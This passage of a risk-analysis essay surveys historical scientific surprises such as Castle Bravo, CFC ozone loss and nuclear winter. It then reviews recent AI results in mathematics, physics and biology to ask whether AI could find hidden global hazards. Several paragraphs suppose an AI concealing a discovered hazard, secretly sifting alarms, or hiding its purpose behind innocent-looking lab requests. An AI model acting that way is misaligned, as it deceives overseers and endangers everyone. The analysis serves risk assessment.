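The United States exploded the Castle Bravo device at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Los Alamos scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, and fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, according to the laboratory's *66 years ago*. *Castle Bravo*, a history written for the US Defense Department (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), describes the explosion as the only American nuclear test to cause prompt harm to civilians. Fallout reached inhabited islands within hours, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. The fallout also contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

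The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked lithium-7, one of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel. When a neutron hits the other isotope, lithium-6, the reaction produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily with deuterium. Lithium-7 can also produce tritium, but only if the neutron is moving much faster. On this account, lithium-7 supplied most of the unexpected energy.

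The measurements seem to fit this story. On the day of the test, a physics journal published the first observation of tritium from lithium-7. The reported cross section was about 0.05 barns, but it covered only one of the ways the reaction can happen. By July, Los Alamos had raised the estimate to 0.325 barns, close to the modern value of about 0.3.

But Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say that the explanation is false. At Los Alamos, where both physicists work, calculations with modern computer codes showed that reactions in lithium-7 "did not contribute very significantly" to the yield. This contradicted what they called folklore, so they asked the Livermore laboratory to check. A physicist there got similar results with Livermore's own codes.

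Bates and Chadwick speculate that the designers may have used poor equations for how materials behave under extreme heat and pressure. Few documents explain how anyone resolved the discrepancy at the time, and its cause may never be fully understood.

Outsiders can't easily check this conclusion. The published paper cites a separate Los Alamos report for the calculations without giving the details, and both laboratories design nuclear weapons. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos scientist who took part in the test series and later ran the laboratory, also gave the older account. Still, two laboratories reached the same result with their own codes, which is stronger evidence than an explanation people repeated for decades without testing.

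Before the reassessment, several writers on catastrophic risk relied on the older account. Bostrom based his "Castle Bravissimo" scenario on it, and Ord and colleagues used it as an example of a model error. Ord (2022) also drew on it in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. He argued that the physicists should have been at least 99 per cent sure they had made no major error before risking the atmosphere in 1945, but that American bomb scientists later made one in a somewhat similar calculation, even though they had worked on it for much longer and knew more about fusion.

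The yield was still more than twice the prediction, so these writers are right that experts made a serious mistake when the stakes were high. However, the test is no longer a clear case of a single overlooked reaction, and nobody knows whether the error was in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. If the new account is right, physicists also misdiagnosed the mistake for 70 years. Ord's comparison with the calculation about igniting the atmosphere is imperfect, because the Bravo prediction was a best estimate that could be wrong in either direction, whereas LA-602 deliberately overestimated the danger.

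A better physicist could probably have found the lithium-7 reaction before the test. Bates and Chadwick say that published data on the lithium-7 nucleus should have led people to expect it to produce tritium, and the July estimate relied mostly on measurements that already existed. But if the modern codes are right, adding the reaction would barely have improved the prediction. Whoever found this gap in the calculation could have mistaken it for the whole problem, as later physicists apparently did.

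### Deuterium and tritium

During the Second World War, physicists discovered that deuterium fuses with tritium about a hundred times more readily than with other deuterium at the energies that matter for bombs and reactors. The reaction was far easier to start than most experts had expected, and therefore more dangerous. The discovery harmed nobody directly, but it made large-scale fusion possible on Earth.

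Chadwick, Hale and colleagues (2023) found in *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* that the Cambridge physicists who first observed deuterium fusion in 1934 had published enough information to calculate how much energy deuterium and tritium would release by fusing. They didn't do the calculation, which would have given about 18.3 MeV, close to the modern value of 17.6 MeV. Nobody then had enough tritium to test the reaction directly.

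In 1938 Arthur Ruhlig, at the University of Michigan, fired deuterium nuclei at a target containing deuterium. He noticed a few neutrons with much more energy than deuterium fusion could give them. In a short letter, he guessed that some of the collisions had made tritium, which had then fused with deuterium in the target, and he called this second reaction "exceedingly probable". Other physicists cited the letter seven times between 1939 and 1945, but never for this remark.

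Ruhlig was right about the reaction, but the rate he reported was far too high, at about one high-energy event for every thousand ordinary ones. Modern calculations give between one in 100,000 and one in a million, and nobody is sure what caused the discrepancy.

At the 1942 Berkeley meeting where Teller asked about igniting the air, Emil Konopinski suggested looking at tritium. Teller later called this "a mere guess", but in a 1986 interview Konopinski said he had known from pre-war work that the tritium reaction was more likely and released more energy. Chadwick and colleagues think he meant Ruhlig's letter, although their evidence is circumstantial. Konopinski had studied at Michigan around the same time as Ruhlig, and then worked under Bethe, whom Ruhlig thanked in the letter.

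A team at Purdue University measured the reaction in 1943 and found a very large cross section. One member recalled that Bethe "for a time... simply did not believe our results". In 1945 and 1946 Egon Bretscher and his student Anthony French measured it at lower energies at Los Alamos and found the factor of a hundred. French remembered so many pulses on the screen that they first suspected an electrical fault.

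The cause is a resonance, an energy at which two nuclei combine unusually easily. Deuterium and tritium briefly merge into a nucleus of five particles, which has an excited state at 16.84 MeV. The merger supplies 16.79 MeV, so the two nuclei need only about 0.05 MeV of kinetic energy to reach that state. The cross section peaks at about 5 barns, two and a half times what LA-602 allowed for the much larger nitrogen nuclei.

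Chadwick and colleagues say that nobody could have predicted this match before measuring it. A theorist would have had to calculate the energy of the excited state to within about 0.3 per cent. A better reasoner in 1938 could have taken Ruhlig seriously and argued for an experiment, but could not have derived the factor of a hundred from the published literature. The experiment also required tritium, which took one of the world's best cyclotron teams a great deal of work to make. Some important facts depend on near coincidences like this one, and a scientist who cannot run experiments will miss them.

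### Starfish Prime

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. The explosion produced an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that drives sudden currents through wires. In Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away, the pulse knocked out about 300 street lights and set off burglar alarms.

Physicists had known since the first nuclear test that nuclear explosions produce electromagnetic pulses, but they had expected a much weaker one from this test. Many of the instruments recording it went off the scale. Conrad Longmire, a theorist at Los Alamos, soon worked out what they had missed. Gamma rays from a high-altitude explosion knock electrons out of air molecules across a huge area of the upper atmosphere. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of all these electrons at nearly the same time, so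 their radio waves reinforce one another. Longmire's explanation needed only physics that was decades old, so a better theorist could very probably have predicted the strength of the pulse before the test.

The explosion also produced fast electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field trapped in an artificial radiation belt. Physicists had partly expected this too, since Nicholas Christofilos had predicted it and the United States had deliberately made weak, short-lived belts with three small explosions in 1958. But the new belt was far stronger than physicists expected, and some of its electrons were still there years later. Over the following months, the radiation damaged several satellites, including Telstar 1, a communications satellite that NASA had launched the day after the test.

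A better theorist would have had a harder time in this case, because the strength of the belt depended on how many electrons escaped from the debris into regions where the magnetic field could hold them, and the bombs tested in 1958 were hundreds of times smaller. The researchers correctly expected a belt to form but got its strength wrong. The damage was modest because few satellites were in orbit in 1962, but the same explosion today would threaten thousands.

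### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Chemists developed them around 1930 to replace the toxic or flammable fluids used in refrigerators. CFCs do not burn and barely react with anything, and manufacturers later put them in spray cans and foam. In 1973, James Lovelock and his colleagues reported that the gases had spread through the atmosphere and wrote that this was "no conceivable hazard".

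A year later the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained in *Nature* why it was. Because CFCs are so unreactive, nothing removes them from the lower atmosphere. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Chlorine then destroys ozone, the form of oxygen that shields life on the ground from most ultraviolet light, in two steps:

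Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can repeat the cycle. A single atom can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules before some other reaction removes it from the cycle.

Ozone destruction by CFCs comes closest of these cases to a self-sustaining reaction, but the cycle only reuses its chlorine and never makes more. The damage therefore stays in proportion to the amount of CFCs in the air and slowly fades once people stop releasing them.

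Molina and Rowland had found the danger by calculation, before anyone had observed any ozone loss. But by the early 1980s, models built on their work usually predicted a loss of a few per cent over many decades. In 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by roughly a third. A NASA satellite had recorded the same drop, but its software had flagged the lowest readings as possible errors, and scientists were still checking them.

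The models had left out reactions on the surface of icy clouds that form over Antarctica in winter. These reactions convert chlorine from harmless compounds into forms that attack ozone as soon as the Sun returns. Susan Solomon and her colleagues proposed this in 1986, and expeditions soon confirmed that chlorine was destroying the ozone. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and the World Meteorological Organization expects Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level in about 2066.

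A better reasoner could probably have warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) threatened the ozone layer decades before scientists did in 1974. Laboratory chemists had shown in the 1930s that chlorine speeds up the breakdown of ozone, and anyone who asked where such a stable gas ends up would have had most of what they needed to predict the damage. Few people had a reason to ask, because refrigerant makers and stratosphere researchers worked in different fields. The Antarctic ozone hole would have been much harder to predict, since it depended on cloud reactions that hardly anyone had studied.

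In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated what would have happened if CFC production had kept growing. In their simulation, about two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, had described a worse possibility in his prize lecture. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine, and he said that if industry had happened to use bromine compounds in its products, an ozone hole could have opened everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, before chemists knew enough to recognise it.

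That is probably the closest real history comes to a type-0 vulnerability, because the product would have looked harmless and sold well. But the harm would have built up over years, and people could have measured it and stopped.

### Nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is the cooling that might follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities rose into the stratosphere and blocked sunlight. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, but there is no rain in the stratosphere, so soot can stay there for years.

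Crutzen and John Birks raised the problem in 1982 in *The Atmosphere after a Nuclear War*. They had begun by studying how nuclear fireballs might damage ozone, then realised that smoke from fires could matter more. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published the first detailed estimates. In their main scenario, temperatures in the middle of continents fell to between −15°C and −25°C.

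By then nuclear weapons had existed for 37 years. The US National Academy of Sciences had formally reviewed the worldwide effects of a nuclear war in 1975, considering dust and ozone but largely overlooking smoke. Scientists already knew that volcanic eruptions could cool the whole planet, and Allied bombers had set off firestorms in German and Japanese cities during the Second World War. A better reasoner could have combined these facts in the 1950s and recognized the effect as at least a serious possibility. Bostrom notes that Cold War planners largely ignored it, so they may have believed that a country that struck first could escape almost unharmed.

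Scientists still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a better climate model and got a milder result, closer to autumn than winter. Sagan later warned that smoke from the burning oil wells of Kuwait in 1991 might disturb the climate of much of Asia, but most of the smoke stayed low and the effects were local. Since then the estimates have risen again. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues calculated that 150 million tonnes of soot would cool the planet by an average of 7 to 8°C for several years. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could cause more than five billion deaths from famine.

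These climate models give mostly similar results for the effects of soot in the stratosphere. Researchers disagree about how much soot would get there, which depends on how much of a modern city would burn, how sooty the fires would be and how high the smoke would rise. A team at Los Alamos found in 2018 that a war between India and Pakistan would send up too little soot to affect the climate much. Robock's group replied that the team had assumed too little fuel. Smoke from large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 did reach the stratosphere and rose further as sunlight warmed it, which supports one step of the theory. The US National Academies reviewed the question again in 2025 and found large uncertainties in several of the other steps.

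Ord says we do not know how bad a nuclear winter would be, but he considers human extinction a real possibility. Most published estimates describe mass starvation rather than extinction. Unlike ozone loss, nuclear winter has never been fully tested, and a full test would require a nuclear war.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Scientists do sometimes find a hazard before the technology exists. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned about mirror-image bacteria in the *Science* article *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*. Many of life's molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known organisms use the same ones. A bacterium built entirely from the opposite forms might escape many of the immune defences and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check, and it could spread through people, animals and plants. Nobody can make such an organism yet,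 and the group thought that doing so was at least a decade away. Some of them had worked towards making one, but they recommended that nobody do so unless new evidence shows that it would be safe. They reasoned from known biology and could be partly wrong, but they published their warning while the work was still easy to stop.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What experts expected | What they found | How long it went unnoticed | What revealed it | Could a better reasoner have found it sooner? |
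|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo | 6 to 7 megatons | 15 megatons | Until the test; the cause is still unknown | Measurement | Unknown |
| Deuterium-tritium fusion | A smaller advantage over deuterium alone | About 100 times likelier | 5 to 8 years after the first hint | Measurement | Only that it deserved a test |
| Starfish Prime, pulse | A weak pulse | Street lights failed 1,400 km away | Until the test | Measurement | Very probably |
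| Starfish Prime, radiation belt | A weak, brief belt | A strong belt that lasted for years | Until the test | Measurement | Partly |
| CFCs, gradual ozone loss | No hazard | A threat to the whole ozone layer | About 44 years | Calculation | Probably, by decades |
| CFCs, Antarctic hole | A loss of a few per cent | A loss of roughly a third each spring | Several years | Measurement | Partly |
| Nuclear winter | Minor effects on climate | Possibly years of severe cooling | About 37 years | Calculation | Probably, by decades |
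| Mirror-image bacteria | A useful research tool | Possibly a global disease | Identified in advance | Reasoning | People found it in time |

Ozone loss and nuclear winter went unnoticed for longest, and they were the only two effects that people found by calculation. The necessary facts had already been published, but in separate fields whose researchers seldom read one another's work, so someone who knew all those fields well would have had an advantage. Greater intelligence would have helped less with the effects that people discovered by measurement, because most of these depended on a number that nobody could calculate reliably.

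Neither ozone depletion nor nuclear winter would have made a good secret weapon. Ozone depletion resulted from industrial production of CFCs, which peaked at about a million tonnes a year, and a nuclear winter requires a nuclear war. An AI that had understood the ozone problem in 1950 could have exploited it only by saying nothing while people kept making CFCs, then waiting decades for the result.

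These histories cannot show how often new technologies have a serious hidden danger, because each is famous for something that experts missed, and nobody has counted the technologies that brought no such surprise. Five bad surprises would be a rate of 10 per cent among 50 comparable technologies, but only 0.1 per cent among 5,000.

None of these effects was a runaway process that destroyed the planet. That is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would have survived to record such a process (the observer selection effect). The record gives stronger support for concern about slow, worldwide damage. Technologies in ordinary use have caused such damage unrecognised for decades, and an AI could plausibly notice another example before we do. Sudden planetary destruction has no precedent, so the case that it could happen has to rest on theory.

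## What AI systems have found that human experts missed

An AI that has read the literature of every field might have noticed the dangers of CFCs and nuclear winter sooner than scientists did. Some direct evidence on whether AI systems find things that specialists overlook has appeared since 2025. Most of it comes from mathematics, where a computer can check a proof line by line. Checking a claim about nature usually takes an experiment.

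### Solutions that were already in print

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of OpenAI, wrongly announced that the company's model GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed.

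The episode embarrassed OpenAI, but the search was useful. Few people know these problems better than Bloom, yet GPT-5 found papers that were new to him. Terence Tao considered this kind of search the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. But GPT-5 searched for answers to questions Erdős had already asked, whereas in 1950 hardly anyone was asking where CFCs end up.

### A test on 68 open problems

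In 2026 AI systems began to solve problems that no one had solved before. In May, for example, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Erdős about distances between points in a plane. Tao warned in a lecture that most such evidence had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Companies announced their successes but not their failures, and often left out the cost and the amount of human help. It was also hard to tell how much of a solution already existed in the literature.

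Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released a test in September 2026 that deals with most of these complaints. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe how Bloom picked 68 of Erdős's open conjectures whose solutions would each deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Five AI models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. They worked without human guidance or internet access, and had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

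A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, taking about 15 hours on each. The other four models solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture during this run, but it spent $405, so the result didn't count. At $300 an attempt, two successes in 68 attempts cost roughly $10,000 per solution.

Epoch made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. These results are not comparable with the benchmark score, because the number of attempts and the money spent varied between conjectures. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 of the 68 conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution. It completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures without solving any.

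One of the five was a question that Erdős first asked in 1931 and called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every possible selection has a different total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős wanted to know how small the largest number can be. He conjectured that in a set of n numbers it can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2^n.

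Disproofs are the kind of mathematical discovery most relevant to hidden hazards. The conclusion of a safety argument is universal, for example that no collision in a given machine can destroy the planet, so a hidden hazard would be a counterexample. Two of Astra's five solutions were disproofs, so AI can sometimes find an exception to a rule that experts had believed for decades, although Bloom had told Astra exactly which rules to test.

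### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by a more capable model that it had not made public. They cover 372 groups of results, in most areas of mathematics. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and published results from roughly 9 per cent of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 groups, or about 6 per cent of the problems posed, and solutions to special cases for another 27 per cent of the groups. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result used as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its paid service.

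OpenAI began making corrections almost immediately. On 7 October it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Leech and colleagues regard repairs on this scale as normal for research mathematics. They were more concerned about how little anyone had checked. Only 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the Lean versions stated the original problems correctly.

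Even the results that passed Lean's checks were hard to follow. One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can find approximate answers to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for as long as her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, had known her. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson writes that he is fairly sure the proof is correct, because it has a Lean certificate, but that almost nobody has understood any of the new proofs. A mathematician quoted in *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) said that he would have thrown one of the papers in the bin if it had reached him as a journal editor.

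How much of the work humans did is also uncertain. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT replied that people should treat this claim as unverified until others can run the model. For an earlier batch of ten results in August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that humans prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. Experts told Scientific American that two of the ten used published ideas without properly citing them.

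Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) has since provided some outside confirmation. It listed 17 of Epoch's 68 conjectures, all of which were open in August, as solved by 29 October. That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but many came from the October release. Epoch's 3 per cent score was therefore out of date within two months as a guide to what the best systems could do, although it remains the fairest comparison of models under equal conditions.

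The clearest case of experts believing something false may be the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI said on 26 October that its model had disproved. Roughly, the hypothesis is that no computer program can solve certain logic puzzles much faster than by trying an exponentially growing number of possibilities, and hundreds of papers assume it. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the company asked a group including the scientists who proposed the hypothesis to examine the argument. If the disproof holds up, specialists relied on a false assumption for more than 25 years. They always knew it was unproven, though, whereas most people don't know which assumptions behind a safety review are unproven.

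### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from a set of definitions and assumptions, but a person still has to check that the definitions describe the intended problem. That check partly failed for OpenAI's most famous result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which it announced in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wanted to know for nearly 90 years whether the solutions always stay well behaved. OpenAI's model produced a proof that they don't, because the fluid's speed, for example, can become infinite in a finite time.

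A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem, but by a different route. OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

Even a perfect proof would not show that real water can do anything alarming, because the equations treat a fluid as continuous, whereas water consists of molecules. The equations would stop describing the water long before any part of it reached an infinite speed. Experiments would have to determine whether a real fluid comes close to such behaviour.

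The same gap would affect a search for hazards. Lean can remove nearly all the calculation errors from a safety argument, but it can't verify that the theory is true or that it applies to the situation. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, written in Lean, would have passed every check and still been wrong, because his assumptions left out radioactivity.

Formal checking also takes a lot of work. The May disproof of Erdős's conjecture about distances is 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to prove from scratch a deep result that the paper could cite. A model may therefore find a correct argument but run out of money before finishing the Lean proof, so Epoch's scores could understate mathematical ability.

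### Theoretical physics

The largest AI result in physics so far is also mathematical. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions match experiments extremely well. But mathematicians had never proved that a realistic version of the theory is consistent without approximations. In October OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof and gave it to five outside physicists, who said on 10 November that they were satisfied with it.

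The five checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, stated the right problem. They did not claim to fully understand the written proof, which OpenAI had not yet published. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem. He called the proof a very important milestone but doubted it would change how physicists work, since they already trusted the theory.

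Witten said that the proof builds on methods Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, which had no obvious flaw but were extremely complicated. He said people would have finished the job by the 1990s if there had been "ten Balabans". He knows of no similar starting point for the other half of the official problem, which concerns the masses of the particles that the theory predicts, and he guessed that a solution was "pretty far off". If he is right about the proof's origins, the AI did an enormous amount of skilled work to carry out a plan that a human had already made. Such work could still help to reveal hazards, because some calculations may have gone undone only because they were too long.

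An earlier case, from February 2026, involved a kind of interaction between gluons, the particles that bind quarks together, that physicists had long assumed could not happen. A small group of physicists found an exception to the usual argument and calculated the interaction by hand for up to six gluons. GPT-5.2 simplified their long expressions, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. Another OpenAI model then proved the formula in about 12 hours. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that researchers at Harvard and Cambridge verified it, but they co-wrote the paper, so this was not an independent check.

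The gluon case resembles a flawed safety argument, because an accepted proof that something could not happen depended on an unnoticed assumption. Humans found the flaw, and AI worked out its consequences. The exception poses no practical danger because it applies only to motions that real particles cannot have.

Benchmarks give a less selective picture. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) presents 71 unpublished problems, each about the size of a small research project, written by more than 50 physicists. GPT-5 solved about one in 20, and about one in ten when it could write and run code. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures are only a starting point. The problems also have known answers, so a good score would show that a model can do difficult physics, but not that it can notice what physicists have missed.

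### Mistakes in published papers

An AI looking for a missed hazard could start by checking old safety reviews for errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used GPT-5 to search papers from leading AI conferences and journals for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or numbers that did not match. Human experts reviewed 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263 (83 per cent). Most were minor, and only a few might have affected a paper's results.

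Serious errors seem to be much harder to find. For *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), Son, Hong and colleagues collected 83 papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21 per cent of them. Only 6 per cent of the errors it reported matched a known one, though some of the rest may have been real mistakes that nobody had recorded. The model is old by now, and its successors would surely do better.

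The two studies used different models and papers, but part of the contrast comes from how common the errors were. If nearly every paper has several small slips, most alarms will be correct. Serious flaws are rare, so even a good checker will raise more false alarms than true ones when looking for them.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 safety arguments has a serious flaw, and that an AI detects half of the flawed arguments and wrongly flags 1 in 100 of the sound ones. Among 100,000 arguments, it would correctly flag 50 and wrongly flag 999, so about one alarm in 21 would point to a serious flaw. If one serious flaw in 1,000 hides a catastrophe, as in the earlier illustration, the AI would raise about 21,000 alarms for every catastrophic hazard it found.

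An AI that wanted to exploit a hazard would have to find the real one among those alarms, by calculation where possible and by experiment where necessary. A safety reviewer has an easier task, because it is often enough to treat a doubtful experiment as dangerous until somebody resolves the doubt. False alarms therefore hinder secret exploitation more than caution, although an AI that only wanted to bluff would not need to know which alarm was real.

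### The disputed enzyme

The best example of an AI choosing what to investigate comes from biology. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*. Anthropic's scientists had told Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting and poorly understood reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and selected 20 for a closer look.

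One copy of Claude noticed a row of short, repeated pieces of DNA beside an enzyme gene in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement looks like CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Researchers had already identified the enzyme, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* says that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and a second, mysterious protein as parts of a larger system.

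Anthropic's human scientists did all the laboratory work. They built the system and confirmed that the repeats produce short pieces of RNA, as Claude had predicted. This supports the idea that the repeats have a function, but nobody knows what it is. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that other scientists had not yet reviewed the results, and that a team at Stanford University had independently described a similar but distinct system.

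A few days later, Mestre, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the claim that Claude had made the discovery on its own. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says that his group had studied the system for four years without publishing, that it had shared its research with Claude, and that Anthropic's finding matched its work. Claude may have used the group's data, or both could have found the same pattern in the same public databases. Either way, at least one group of specialists had not missed it.

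A similar argument followed the Navier–Stokes announcement. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the dispute as a question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

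Whoever is right, humans were already working close to both discoveries. If an AI finds something just beyond published science, somebody else may soon find it too. The disputes also point to an advantage an AI could have regardless of its intelligence. If scientists discuss unpublished results with it, and its developer or the AI itself can use what they say, it could combine private findings from laboratories that know nothing of one another. Neither dispute has established that this happened.

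### Why software is a weak guide

AI models have found software flaws that human reviewers had missed for years. This is evidence that they can spot what experts overlook, but it doesn't show that they could find flaws in our understanding of physics at a similar rate.

People write software quickly and in huge quantities, and nearly every large program contains errors, so a search is likely to find some. A model can also read the complete code, run it thousands of times and see within seconds whether an attack works. If the attack fails, the model can change one line and try again. Physicists, by contrast, have to infer the laws of nature from experiments, and they have already tested the laws that govern ordinary matter in a very wide range of conditions. Testing a proposed exception may require an expensive machine, and if the exception were a global hazard, the first successful test would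 cause the disaster.

| Kind of finding | Fastest convincing check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | A computer checks every step | Whether the statement fits the problem, and whether it describes nature |
| Software flaw | Run the program | How many other systems have the same flaw |
| Mistake in a paper | An expert reworks the passage | Whether the mistake changes the conclusion |
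| Pattern in DNA | Search the database again, then test it in a laboratory | What the pattern does |
| New physical effect | Measure it | Whether it persists at larger scales or in other conditions |

AI laboratories train models partly by rewarding answers that a computer can check, which gives the models far more practice at mathematics and programming than at experimental science. They have probably improved less at experimental science than their progress in the other two fields suggests.

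### Good engineering, rejected research

Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), tested how models handle research questions whose answers can't be checked automatically. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected the results for both papers. A repeat on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

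Two papers are too few to give a failure rate, and researchers may judge a machine's attempt at their own question harshly. Stronger models have also come out since July. Still, this kind of test is probably closer to a hazard search than an Erdős problem is, because the agents had to decide which experiments would settle the question and whether their evidence was good enough. An AI hunting for an unknown effect would face the same decisions without an expert to correct it.

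Adamczewski and Bloom say their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his work, discovering what to prove is often much harder than proving it. Safety reviewers have the same difficulty with reactions that nobody has thought of. The enzyme search is the main evidence that AI can help with this step, though humans chose the enzyme family and the databases.

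### Which parts of a search could go faster

Current AI systems could compare thousands of papers from different fields faster than people can, and check whether a seemingly harmless assumption in one contradicts a measurement in another. Such a search might catch hazards like ozone loss from CFCs and nuclear winter. There is fairly good evidence that AI systems can do this when somebody supplies the question, but little evidence that they can do it without one.

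AI systems could also speed up derivation. A system that could complete Balaban's programme could plausibly have predicted the strength of the Starfish Prime pulse before the test. It might also do many long calculations that no human has had the patience to attempt. The results would depend on known laws, so they could reveal an overlooked consequence of accepted physics but not a failure of it.

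Simulation is an intermediate case. The agents in the Kirgis study could write and run their own experiments in software, and a physics simulation takes much the same engineering. But a simulation's results are only as accurate as its inputs. Even repeated AI simulations of a burning atmosphere in 1942 would have relied on a guess about how easily two nitrogen nuclei fuse.

Only experiments could supply that number or reveal the resonance in deuterium–tritium fusion. AI might need fewer experiments by choosing better ones, but none of the results from 2025 and 2026 suggests that it can do without them when the answer depends on an unmeasured quantity.

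For now, an AI needs people to make new measurements. Anthropic says that human scientists perform all the experiments in its biology laboratory, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has not ruled out letting Claude operate the equipment. Relying on people makes a secret search harder but not impossible, because an AI could request a series of innocent-looking measurements without giving the real reason, much as the US government hid the purpose of the work from most workers at Oak Ridge.

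None of these studies used an AI to look for a hidden global hazard, so any estimate of its chances has to extrapolate from easier tasks. Researchers could test this ability more safely on hazards that people have already found. For example, they could train a model only on text written before 1974, give it the chemistry and meteorology of the time, and check whether it identified CFCs as a hazard without a hint. They would also need to count how many harmless products it wrongly flagged. The test wouldn't be fair with today's models, because their training data all covers the ozone hole.

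## Whether a modest scientific lead would be enough

Nobody has tested whether an AI can find a hidden global hazard, so people who disagree about the danger mostly argue from theory. Some worry that an AI could discover new laws of physics, and others that it could find a new use for known laws. These worries need different answers, because physicists have good evidence about which laws operate at ordinary energies but know much less about everything those laws allow.

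### Recipes for ruin

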